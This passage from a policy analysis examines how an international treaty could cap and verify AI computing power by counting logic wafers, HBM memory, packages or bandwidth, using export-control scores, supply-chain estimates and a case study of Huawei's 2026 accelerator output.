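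Making HBM in secret would be harder than storing it, but a country could do it by converting part of a declared DRAM plant, without building a secret factory. The early stages use mostly the same machines as ordinary DRAM, and the change wouldn't be visible from outside the building. Suppose CXMT secretly moved 15,000 of its 300,000 wafers a month to HBM. At a yield of 25%, those wafers would produce about 2.8 million stacks a year, enough for 350,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. At 70%, they would produce nearly 8 million, enough for almost a million accelerators.

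The plant would still need equipment to drill the holes and to thin, stack and test the dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT hadn't yet installed the equipment it needed to convert its ordinary lines, but that it inevitably would. They also thought export restrictions on the best bonding machines would have limited effect, because older machines can do the same work more slowly. Inspectors inside a plant could recognise HBM wafers from the layout of the dies, but they would have to visit ordinary DRAM plants as well as declared HBM plants, which would add many sites.

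### Can trade statistics isolate HBM?

Most customs records don't list HBM separately. If they did, they would be an easy way to check the makers' reports. The six-digit international customs code for memory chips, 8542.32, covers everything from cheap flash memory to HBM, so a rise in South Korea's exports under that code could mean more HBM, more ordinary DRAM or higher prices.

The United States has a narrower code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) introduced it for HBM exported under the licence exception. Exporters must also write the HBM classification on their commercial invoices. But most HBM moves directly between Asian countries, so American export records contain very little of it.

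The parties to a treaty could add a code for HBM to their own customs systems, using the bandwidth-density definition, and report the number of stacks as well as their value. Even then, the figures would leave out memory that never crossed a border as a separate product. Samsung could put its own HBM into an accelerator in South Korea, and Huawei could use Chinese HBM in China. After packaging, the memory would appear in customs records only as part of a processor or server. Customs figures could therefore help confirm shipments from South Korea to TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan, but they couldn't replace a count at the factory.

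### Accelerators without HBM

A count of HBM would miss any accelerator that uses another kind of memory. Cerebras and Groq chips use SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor die. SRAM takes up far more space per bit than the DRAM in HBM, so these chips hold much less data. Cerebras's wafer-scale WSE-3 has 44 GB, and Groq's first chip had only 0.23 GB.

An AI model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. To hold it, an operator would need four B300s, 23 WSE-3s or more than 4,300 of Groq's first chips. The WSE-3 and Groq's chips use SRAM, which has the advantage of speed, and customers want them mainly for inference, which means running a trained model.

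The market for such chips is no longer small. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras through 2028 to make its models respond faster. That much power could run roughly 750,000 Nvidia H100s, although the two kinds of chip do different amounts of work per watt. Nvidia had licensed Groq's inference technology a month earlier. A count of HBM stacks would leave out all of this computing unless the designers added HBM to their chips.

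Cerebras's machines can also train models, by feeding in the parameters from separate cabinets of ordinary memory. The company has published models trained this way, but they were far smaller than the leading models of their time. There is no public sign that anyone has trained a frontier model on Cerebras or Groq chips.

The other substitutes, GDDR and the low-power LPDDR memory in phones, are slower than HBM but much easier to buy. Patel and colleagues think neither suits the leading language models, either for large-scale inference or for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores.

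The claim about inference is too broad because inference has two stages that need different amounts of bandwidth. OhmyNews explains that a processor first reads the user's whole request, which requires a lot of calculation but relatively little bandwidth. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It fetches the parameters from memory again for every token, so memory speed limits how fast it can write the answer.

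For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter, a single 950PR would need about 31 milliseconds to read them at 1.6 TB/s, while a 950DT would need about 12 milliseconds at 4 TB/s. In practice the model is too large for one chip and operators handle many requests at once, but faster memory gives a similar advantage.

Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference (reading the request) and the 950DT for training and the second stage (writing the answer), according to Reuters in The Standard. GDDR would be fast enough for the first stage. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, already sold for servers and workstations, gets 1.8 TB/s from GDDR7, slightly more than the 950PR gets from its HBM. An operator could use cards like this to read requests and save its HBM for writing answers. Qualcomm has also announced an inference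 card for 2026 with 768 GB of LPDDR.

SemiAnalysis's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, because the model has to write huge numbers of answers during training, and writing them is the stage that needs the most bandwidth. Software can halve the data that the processor has to fetch by storing each parameter in one byte instead of two, as OhmyNews points out, but this also helps chips with HBM, so HBM keeps its lead. Flash storage is cheaper still but too slow for this work. UA.News reports that Nvidia and the Japanese flash maker Kioxia have tested it as an addition to HBM, with 144 drives connected to one system.

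A treaty could include GDDR and LPDDR by counting the total bandwidth between a processor and all its DRAM. The United States adopted this measure in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets one of its limits at 6,500 GB/s per chip and explicitly includes GDDR. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the exporter's figures.

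Inspectors would have to make this count on finished accelerators, because they can't tell from a GDDR chip leaving the factory whether it will go into a games computer or a data centre. The count would still miss SRAM, which isn't DRAM, but a count of logic-die area would include it because SRAM is part of the logic die.

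## How much computing power each unit stands for

A cap on wafers, dies, packages or memory limits computing power only if each unit stands for a known amount of it. Inspectors need a single measure of speed to compare accelerators.

Chipmakers quote peak rates in TFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations a second. Each chip has several rates because it works faster on shorter numbers. Lenovo Press lists Nvidia's H200 at 990 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 for 8-bit numbers. It also lists rates twice as high "with structural sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because half the numbers are zero. Developers rarely train large models that way, so the tables below use the 16-bit dense rate, which skips nothing. The dense and sparse rates are easy to confuse. Nvidia lists the H200's 16-bit rate as 1,979 TFLOPS and says only in a footnote that this is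 the sparse rate.

### Nine accelerators compared

Each row describes one package:

| Accelerator | Dense 16-bit rate (TFLOPS) | Computing dies (mm²) | HBM (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 814 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | about 1,330 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 814 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 814 | 141 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | about 920 | 256 | 6.0 |
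| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | up to 1,716 | 192 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | up to 1,716 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | unpublished | 192 | 7.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 4,000 | up to 1,716 | 288 | 22 |

The H100's rate and memory figures come from Nvidia's datasheet, the MI325X's from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, and the B200's and B300's memory capacities from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Blackwell and Rubin each have two computing dies close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, so the table uses that maximum as their die size. The 910C's rate is less certain, with estimates from about 750 to 800 TFLOPS. AMD's newer MI355X, at about 2,500 TFLOPS, is in the same range as the B200.

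Dividing each rate by the other columns gives the computing power behind each unit, in TFLOPS:

| Accelerator | Per package | Per cm² of logic | Per GB | Per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 18 | 1.5 | 37 |
| Ascend 910C | 780 | 59 | 6.1 | 244 |
| H100 | 989 | 121 | 12.4 | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 121 | 7.0 | 206 |
| MI325X | 1,300 | 141 | 5.1 | 217 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 131 | 11.7 | 281 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 131 | 7.8 | 281 |
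| TPU v7 | 2,307 | – | 12.0 | 312 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 233 | 13.9 | 182 |
| **Highest ÷ lowest** | 27 | 13 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| **Without the H20** | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

One package can therefore deliver 27 times as much computing power as another. Logic area, which represents both wafers and dies here, is a more consistent measure, but computing power per unit of area still varies by a factor of 13. Much of that variation comes from the manufacturing process, which ranges from the 7 nm class for the 910C to 3 nm for Rubin. The MI325X also looks slightly better than it should, because AMD puts many supporting circuits on separate dies that the table leaves out.

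Bandwidth is the steadiest unit. Without the H20, computing power per unit of bandwidth varies by a factor of only 1.7 across the chips, because designers raise bandwidth along with computing speed. But they do this for commercial reasons, and export controls can give them a reason not to. Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed to comply with US export controls but kept its bandwidth high.

### The H100 and H200: more memory, the same computing

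The H200 has the same logic die and computing rate as the H100, but newer memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* reports that the H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth.

Suppose Nvidia makes 10,000 H100s one year and 10,000 H200s the next. The total high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the chips rises from 800,000 GB to 1.41 million GB, but their total computing power stays the same. If a treaty meant to freeze computing power capped HBM at 800,000 GB, Nvidia could make only about 5,700 H200s, with 43% less total computing power than the 10,000 H100s. Nvidia could undo that cut by going back to 80 GB per chip.

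Something similar happened across Nvidia's whole range in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's use of HBM nearly tripled that year, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while its use of CoWoS wafers only doubled, from 187,000 to 377,000. Epoch AI attributes much of the rise in HBM to the larger memory on each chip, particularly the B300's 288 GB.

### The H20: plenty of silicon, little computing

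Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within American export limits. Its logic die is the same size as the H100's, and it goes through the same kind of packaging and carries 96 GB of HBM, but it computes at only 15% of the H100's rate. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* puts the H200 at six times the H20's computing power, and the rates in the table give a ratio of 6.7.

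The cost of making an H20 also shows how much hardware goes into it. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock after the restrictions of April 2025. For the 600,000 to 700,000 chips involved, that comes to between $2,700 and $3,200 each. Epoch AI puts the cost of making an H200 at $3,480. An H20 therefore costs at least three-quarters as much to make as an H200 but has about a seventh of its computing power.

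Counting wafers, dies, packages or high-bandwidth memory overstates the H20's computing power. Together, 650,000 H20s have the computing rate of about 97,000 H100s, but they would use as many packages and as much logic silicon as 650,000 H100s. Measured in gigabytes of memory, each H20 would count for 20% more than an H100.

An error in this direction uses up a country's allowance without letting extra computing through. Giving a slowed chip a lower score is riskier, because someone might restore the missing performance. If Nvidia disables circuits permanently, by burning fuses on the die, inspectors could reasonably count the chip at its reduced rate. A software limit may not last. In 2021, Nvidia restricted how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction. There is no public sign that anyone has restored an H20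 to the H100's speed, but inspectors would want to see how the maker had slowed a chip before they gave it a lower score.

### How new generations loosen a cap

Rubin arrived about four years after the H100 and has four times its computing rate per package. To hold total computing steady over those years, a treaty would have had to cut the number of packages by about 30% every year. The computing rate per unit of logic area rose by a factor of only 1.9, so a treaty that capped logic area would have needed an annual cut of 15%.

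Most of the gain in computing power per square centimetre came with Rubin's move to 3 nm. Blackwell delivers 2.3 times as much computing power per package as the H100 but only about 8% more per square centimetre, because Nvidia mostly added silicon and stayed with the same family of manufacturing processes. A cap on wafers would therefore have limited total computing power fairly well until the move to 3 nm.

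For memory, the change in computing power per unit depends on which unit is counted. The H100 uses five stacks of HBM and Rubin uses eight, so computing power per stack rose by a factor of 2.5. It rose by only 12% per gigabyte and fell by 38% per unit of bandwidth. A fixed cap on bandwidth would therefore have become tighter over the four years, at least by this measure.

But the 16-bit rate understates Rubin's progress. Nvidia has put most of its effort into arithmetic on shorter numbers, and at 8 bits Rubin reaches about 17,500 TFLOPS, nearly nine times the H100's rate. By that measure, the number of packages would have had to fall by 42% a year, and even a bandwidth cap would have loosened by about a third. Similarly, the B300 has the same 16-bit rate as the B200, but its 4-bit rate is about 50% higher. If developers learn to train well with shorter numbers, a treaty that measures only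 16-bit computing will miss much of the growth.

### Which resource matters for which work

A large training run needs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, so the computing rate largely determines how long it takes. If 100,000 H100s sustained 40% of their peak rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them about 29 days. The same number of H200s would take about as long. H20s would take 195 days, or somewhat less if their faster memory let them sustain a higher share of their peak.

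The last column of the second table helps explain why other work depends more on memory. Dividing a rate in TFLOPS by a bandwidth in TB/s gives the number of operations a chip can perform for every byte it reads. An H100 can perform 295 and an H20 only 37.

When a model writes an answer, each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. A chip that serves a single request therefore performs only one operation per byte and spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. Operators improve on this by serving many requests at once, so the chip uses each parameter it reads for all of them. With 30 requests, the H100 performs 30 operations per byte, and memory bandwidth still limits its speed. The H20 has 19% more bandwidth than the H100, so by this simple estimate it would write about 19% faster.

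The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous requests and reaches its full 6.7-fold lead only at around 300. The true crossover is probably higher, because each request has its own KV cache that the chip must read separately. This cache stores intermediate results and grows with the length of the text. SemiAnalysis says the H200's extra memory and bandwidth matter most when these caches are large.

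Memory capacity matters too. A trillion-parameter model that takes up 1,000 GB would fit in a server with eight H200s (1,128 GB) but not in one with eight H100s (640 GB).

Bandwidth matters for training as well as inference. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that more bandwidth helps developers train larger models, keep their chips busy and use "mixture of experts" designs, which activate only some of a model's parameters for each token. Reinforcement learning needs bandwidth for writing answers and arithmetic for updating the parameters. A treaty that measures only arithmetic will miss more as frontier developers use more of their computing power to write answers, during training or afterwards. Measured by arithmetic alone, an H20 is worth a seventh of an H100, though it is the better chip for some of the work of writing answers.

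### Scoring each chip

The parties could correct a count of units by multiplying each unit by a score, as the Montreal Protocol does with ozone-depleting chemicals. American export rules already have a suitable score, called total processing performance (TPP). Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two multiplied numbers. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together. If it works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The rate has to be the one for dense matrices.

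For the H200 at 16 bits, half of 989.5 TFLOPS is 494.75 MacTOPS:

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the score is the same. Using the sparse rate by mistake would give 31,664.

A second measure, performance density, is the score divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. It counts only dies made with non-planar transistors. For the H200:

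15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Without this second measure, a designer could split a powerful chip into several weaker ones. A quarter of an H200 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, far above the limit for a chip of that size.

The United States has tried using a weighted total as a quota. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, most countries could import about 50,000 "H100-equivalents", according to CSIS. That quota would cover about 22,000 B200s or 334,000 H20s. Rubin's TPP at 8 bits is about 140,000, so the quota would cover fewer than 6,000 Rubin chips. Because more powerful chips use up more of the quota, the cap wouldn't loosen with each new generation, as it would if it simply counted packages.

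A score applies to a finished design, so inspectors could use it to weight dies and packages but not blank wafers or loose HBM stacks. They would have to leave counts of wafer starts and memory unweighted or weight them using the maker's plans.

The score itself also becomes outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted a measure that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international group that coordinates export controls, had agreed on in December 2005. The measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, rates computers in "weighted teraFLOPS" and was designed for scientific computing with 64-bit numbers, which AI hardly uses. An H100 reaches up to 67 TFLOPS at 64 bits but a B300 only about 1.3, so the old measure would rank the newer chip far below the older one. TPP may also become outdated if AI arithmetic changes, so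 a treaty would need a committee with the authority to revise the formula.

TPP is also a theoretical peak. The Bureau of Industry and Security bases it on the highest rate the manufacturer advertises. Real programs run more slowly, by an amount that depends on the chip and its software, so two chips with the same TPP can train a model at different speeds. This is probably tolerable for a treaty, because software can improve after the chip ships and the peak sets an upper limit.

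### How designers respond to a limit

Nvidia has already redesigned chips to avoid a numerical limit in export controls. The first American rule, of October 2022, covered chips that exceeded both a computing limit equal to a TPP of 4,800 and a limit of 600 GB/s on connections to other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for China, with connections slowed to 400 GB/s and AI computing rates unchanged. The H800 was therefore legal to export even though its TPP was more than three times the computing limit.

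In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection speed and used TPP and performance density instead. The new rule covers a data-centre chip if it falls into any of these four groups:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H20 meets none of the four. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below 2,400, and its performance density is 2.91, which is 9% below 3.2. Neither the table nor the formulas include memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory and bandwidth than the H100.

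Nvidia responded the same way with its graphics cards for games. The rule exempts chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,280. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,710.

Because of the density limit, a data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes the rule only if it has more than 750 mm² of logic. A designer who wants to export as much computing power as possible therefore has to spread it over a large die. This is one reason the H20 uses so much silicon for so little computing power.

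A treaty that capped the number of units would push designers the other way, towards more computing in each one:

- Under a cap on wafers or die area, they would move to denser processes and remove circuits that AI doesn't need. Nvidia has already done the second without a cap, by giving up most of the B300's 64-bit performance while raising its 4-bit rate.
- Under a cap on packages, they would put more dies in each package.
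- Under a cap on gigabytes, they would attach less memory to each processor.
- Under a cap on bandwidth, they would build chips for training, which needs less of it, or put more SRAM on the logic die.

Under the export rules, Nvidia was able to bring out a compliant product within months and place it within about 2% of a limit. But the rules limit the performance of each chip, not the number of wafers or packages, so they don't show how far designers could take any of these changes.

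A cap on total TPP would remove much of the incentive to split or combine chips, because the total would stay the same, but it would leave memory unlimited. The United States addressed this gap for the H20 in April 2025, when it began to require licences for chips that matched the H20's memory or connection bandwidth. The 6,500 GB/s limit on DRAM bandwidth that it adopted in January 2026 came with a TPP limit of 21,000, and chips below both limits qualify for case-by-case export licences to China. A treaty could likewise cap both total TPP and total bandwidth, so that designers could no longer avoid the limits by reducing one and raising the other. An H20 would use 15% as much of the TPP allowance as an H100, but 119% as much of the bandwidth allowance.

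Introl calculates a TPP of 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, only 1% below the January limit. The government appears to have chosen limits that this chip would meet, rather than AMD designing the chip to fit them. AMD launched the MI325X in 2024, before the limits were set, and the Bureau of Industry and Security names it as an example.

The January rule also discourages new designs built to fit its limits. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). Exporters must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, and the testing laboratory chooses its own samples from each batch. A treaty lasting decades would have to allow new designs, but it could require a score for each one before a fab began making it. Inspectors could then test the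 first finished packages and correct the score before mass production began.

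## Which step limits output, and what the other counts then miss

An accelerator needs logic dies, time on a packaging line and memory. If one of these runs short, extra supplies of the other two can't raise output. The number of accelerators a maker can finish therefore has an upper limit:

N ≤ min(D/d, P, M/m)

Here *N* is the number of accelerators, *D* the number of good logic dies and *d* the number of dies in each accelerator. *P* is the number of packages the lines can make, *M* the number of good HBM stacks and *m* the number of stacks in each accelerator. "Min" means the smallest of the three terms. The number of leading-edge wafers affects the limit because it helps determine *D*.

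Suppose a firm makes a chip like Blackwell, with two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In one year it can get 3 million good dies, 8 million stacks and enough packaging capacity for 1.2 million chips. The dies are enough for 1.5 million chips but the memory for only 1 million, so the firm can make at most 1 million chips.

An inspector's estimate of output would be 50% too high if it were based on dies and 20% too high if it were based on packaging capacity. If the firm got a million more dies the next year, the die count would rise by a third but output wouldn't change. If it instead got 800,000 more memory stacks, it could make 100,000 more chips. Above 9.6 million stacks, packaging would limit output and any further memory would go into storage.

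The firm can keep its million spare dies for the next year, but unused time on a packaging line is lost. Spare fab capacity is harder to recognise, because a fab without orders for AI dies will probably make phone chips instead.

### From chip sales to component use

One way to find the scarcest step is to compare what AI chips use with what the world can supply. Epoch AI did this for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It started with estimates of how many chips of each model the firms had sold, dated them back to when the firms used the components, and added chips that they had made but not sold. It then converted chips into components:

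- logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM spending = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes the dies and memory inside it.

A million B300s show how much the results can differ. The table below assumes 17 chips' worth of good dies per logic wafer, 16 packages per packaging wafer, a packaging yield of 90% and an HBM price of $15 per gigabyte. The supply figures come from Epoch AI's estimates for 2025:

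| Component | Used by a million B300s | World supply in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (3 and 5 nm) | 65,000 | 3.8 million | 1.7% |
| CoWoS wafers | 69,000 | 645,000 | 11% |
| HBM | $4.8 billion | $35 billion | 14% |

The chips need similar numbers of logic and packaging wafers, but the world makes about six times as many of the first.

Epoch AI doesn't use single values like these. Epoch AI repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from a range for each assumption, then reports the middle result. Its methodology gives these shares for 2025:

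| Designer | Advanced logic | CoWoS | HBM by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.4% | 58.5% | 69% |
| Google | – | about 13% | 8% |
| AMD | – | 8.6% | 7% |
| Amazon | – | about 7% | 6% |
| All four | about 10% | about 87% | about 90% |

Google, AMD and Amazon together used less than 3% of the advanced logic. Amazon's CoWoS share is the total minus the shares of Nvidia, Google and AMD. For HBM, TrendForce's estimates add up to 95%. They almost match Epoch AI's for Nvidia but are slightly higher for Google, AMD and Amazon.

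The figures differ between editions of the study. Epoch AI's May 2026 announcement put the four designers' share of advanced logic at about 11% in both 2024 and 2025, whereas the methodology shows it rising from 7.1% to about 10%. A separate Epoch AI summary of the 2025 data gives about 12% for logic and over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM.

Part of the gap arises because the methodology estimates what the firms used during 2025, while the summary estimates what went into the chips of 2025. The firms had started some of those chips in 2024, when supply was smaller. The methodology's figures imply that the four firms used about 560,000 CoWoS wafers, which is 87% of the methodology's supply estimate but would be 93% of the summary's. All the editions estimate that AI chips used most of the packaging and HBM but only about a tenth of the logic.

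A high share of a component's supply going to AI chips doesn't prove that the component is scarce. HBM has few uses outside AI, so AI chips would take most of it even in a glut. Changes in the share from quarter to quarter are more useful, because they show whether supply or demand was growing faster.

### Packaging first, then memory

At the end of 2024, packaging limited output. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the share fell to 83% in the second quarter. It was 86% in the third and 84% in the fourth.

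Anyone who tracked only packaging capacity during 2025 would have overestimated the growth of AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that capacity rose from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month that year, an increase of 69%. The share used by the four designers fell from 98% to 84%, so their use rose by only about 45%.

HBM supply tightened as packaging constraints eased. The four designers' share of HBM rose from 64% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 85% in the next quarter, 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. About half of the first increase came from the market shrinking, because Chinese companies bought much less after stockpiling in late 2024.

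The stockpiling also shows how a count can rise without a matching rise in accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market grew from $4.9 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $7.5 billion in the fourth. But over a third of the fourth quarter's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, didn't go to the four designers, who were already using 98% of CoWoS capacity and couldn't have packaged much more memory. Much of this HBM went into storage in China, and some of it reached accelerators more than a year later.

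The quarterly estimates are uncertain. In many of Epoch AI's simulations, the four designers use more CoWoS in the first quarter of 2025 than was supplied, which is impossible. The annual estimates are more reliable. For all of 2025, the chance that the designers' estimated use exceeds supply is about 0% for CoWoS and 5% for HBM, so they probably did not use all of either supply.

A step can also have a shortage of one variant and a surplus of another. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, the version Blackwell needs, stayed tight. The minimum rule therefore has to count the kind of packaging each chip requires. A total for all CoWoS could show spare capacity that Nvidia couldn't use for its main product.

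Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. This is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks, because Epoch AI assumes a price for each generation of HBM. Much of the rise therefore reflects more memory on each chip rather than buyers bidding up the price.

Logic was a "softer" constraint, to use Epoch AI's term. The leading-edge fabs were busy, but AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers. For packaging and memory, they mostly had to wait for suppliers to build new capacity.

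### Late 2026: all three short

By the autumn of 2026, advanced wafers, advanced packaging and HBM were all hard to buy. Chen (2026) reported in September, in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, that TSMC's two most advanced nodes and its CoWoS lines were still in short supply. In May, Epoch AI wrote that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out and that it expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

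Logic, packaging and memory can all be short, meaning that customers want more than they can buy, even though only one limits the output of a particular chip in a particular month. But the three limits are probably closer together than they were in 2025. Suppliers have little reason to pay for packaging lines that would sit idle for lack of memory, so they tend to expand the scarcest step until another becomes the limit. While the limits are close, counting any of the three would track output fairly well, provided that inspectors counted only the logic that goes into AI chips.

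Designers also respond to a shortage by changing the chip. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia originally planned 1 TB of memory for Rubin Ultra but is now reportedly considering versions with as little as 192 GB. At 192 GB, the same amount of HBM would be enough for about five times as many chips. Even a count of the scarcest component can be a poor measure of output when the amount in each chip changes.

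### A forecast for Huawei

China is a stricter test of this reasoning, because analysts used it to forecast output there. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese fabs could make enough dies in 2026 for more than 5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. But they expected CXMT to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. If they were right, an estimate based on fab capacity would be at least 17 times too high.

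They thought surplus dies were already appearing. They expected SMIC to make enough dies for almost 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, but thought Huawei would ship only 805,000 because it lacked the memory for more. For 2026, they predicted that Huawei's output would fall if nobody smuggled HBM into China. Huawei, however, planned to double its Ascend production, according to KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026*.

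#### What Huawei shipped

The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei's six-month total was about twice the forecast for how many it could make with Chinese HBM in the whole year.

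Huawei will have made some of those chips in 2025, but there is little sign that it was selling off a large stockpile. In August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that buyers had taken all the available 910Cs. In September, Huawei admitted that it couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

IDC's figures may be inaccurate. They give Nvidia 34% of the same market, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites Nvidia's chief executive as saying that its share had fallen to zero. He may have meant only new sales of its leading chips, but such a large gap shows how hard it is to count accelerators in China from outside the country.

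The full-year figures are only estimates. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production at 1.5 million units, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. At its first-half pace, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million. To reach 1.5 million, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. A large increase is plausible because Tom's Hardware reported that full-scale shipments of the new Ascend 950PR would begin then.

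#### Where the memory came from

Epoch AI divides its 1.5 million units by the source of their memory:

| Memory | Model | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM, possibly from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The estimate for Chinese HBM is close to the forecast of 250,000 to 300,000, but partly by luck. Patel and colleagues assumed eight stacks per accelerator, while Epoch AI assumes four for the 950DTs of 2026. The 240,000 chips would therefore need just under a million stacks, or about 1.2 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Epoch AI also assumes that other Chinese firms would take a quarter of CXMT's HBM, which would bring China's total to only about 1.5 million stacks. CXMT seems to have made less HBM than Patel and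 colleagues expected, and Huawei used less of it in each chip.

The two estimates aren't independent either. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, the firm that published the original forecast.

Most of the error came from other memory, the largest part of it in the 750,000 950PRs, which Epoch AI thinks use something closer to LPDDR. Its evidence includes a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the computing dies to be HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as too slow, but Huawei designed the 950PR for reading requests, where memory speed matters less. Their objection still has some force, because the 950PRs are half of the estimated units but provide only about 31% of the total memory bandwidth.

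The stockpile of foreign HBM also helped. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of China's 13 million stockpiled stacks and subtracts what the company used in 2024 and 2025, which would leave enough for 280,000 910Cs. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed share, since at 70% the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000.

Smuggling explains less of the error. Epoch AI estimates that HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, and that smuggling in 2026 added enough for 80,000 more. It infers these amounts from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative. Without the smuggled memory, its estimate for 2026 would still be about 1.27 million chips, well above the previous year's output. The prediction that output would fall assumed that nobody smuggled HBM, and it looks wrong even under that assumption.

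#### Was memory really the limit?

Patel and colleagues were probably right that HBM was Huawei's scarcest component. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months as HBM became more expensive. The forecast failed because it left out unrecorded memory and memory other than HBM.

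The limit on the 950PR is less clear, since LPDDR is easier to get. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's ability to fill its orders depends on SMIC, whose yields remain low. At about 52 good dies per wafer, an estimate for dies of this size based on SMIC's older yields, 750,000 chips with two dies each would need about 29,000 wafers before packaging losses. That is only roughly 4% of a year's production at the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast. But SMIC makes the 950PR on its newest process, which may have much less capacity and lower yields than these figures suggest. Logic could therefore be the limit for the 950PR while memory is the limit for the 950DT.

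An inspector who counted only the HBM that China made in 2026 would have accounted for 16% of Huawei's estimated accelerators and about 14% of their computing power. Including stockpiled and smuggled HBM would have raised the share of accelerators to half. The other half would have been counted only if the 950PR's memory counts as HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian news report, calls it Huawei's own HBM, while Epoch AI thinks it probably isn't HBM. A count of finished accelerators would have included all of them.

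### Choosing a step when the limit moves

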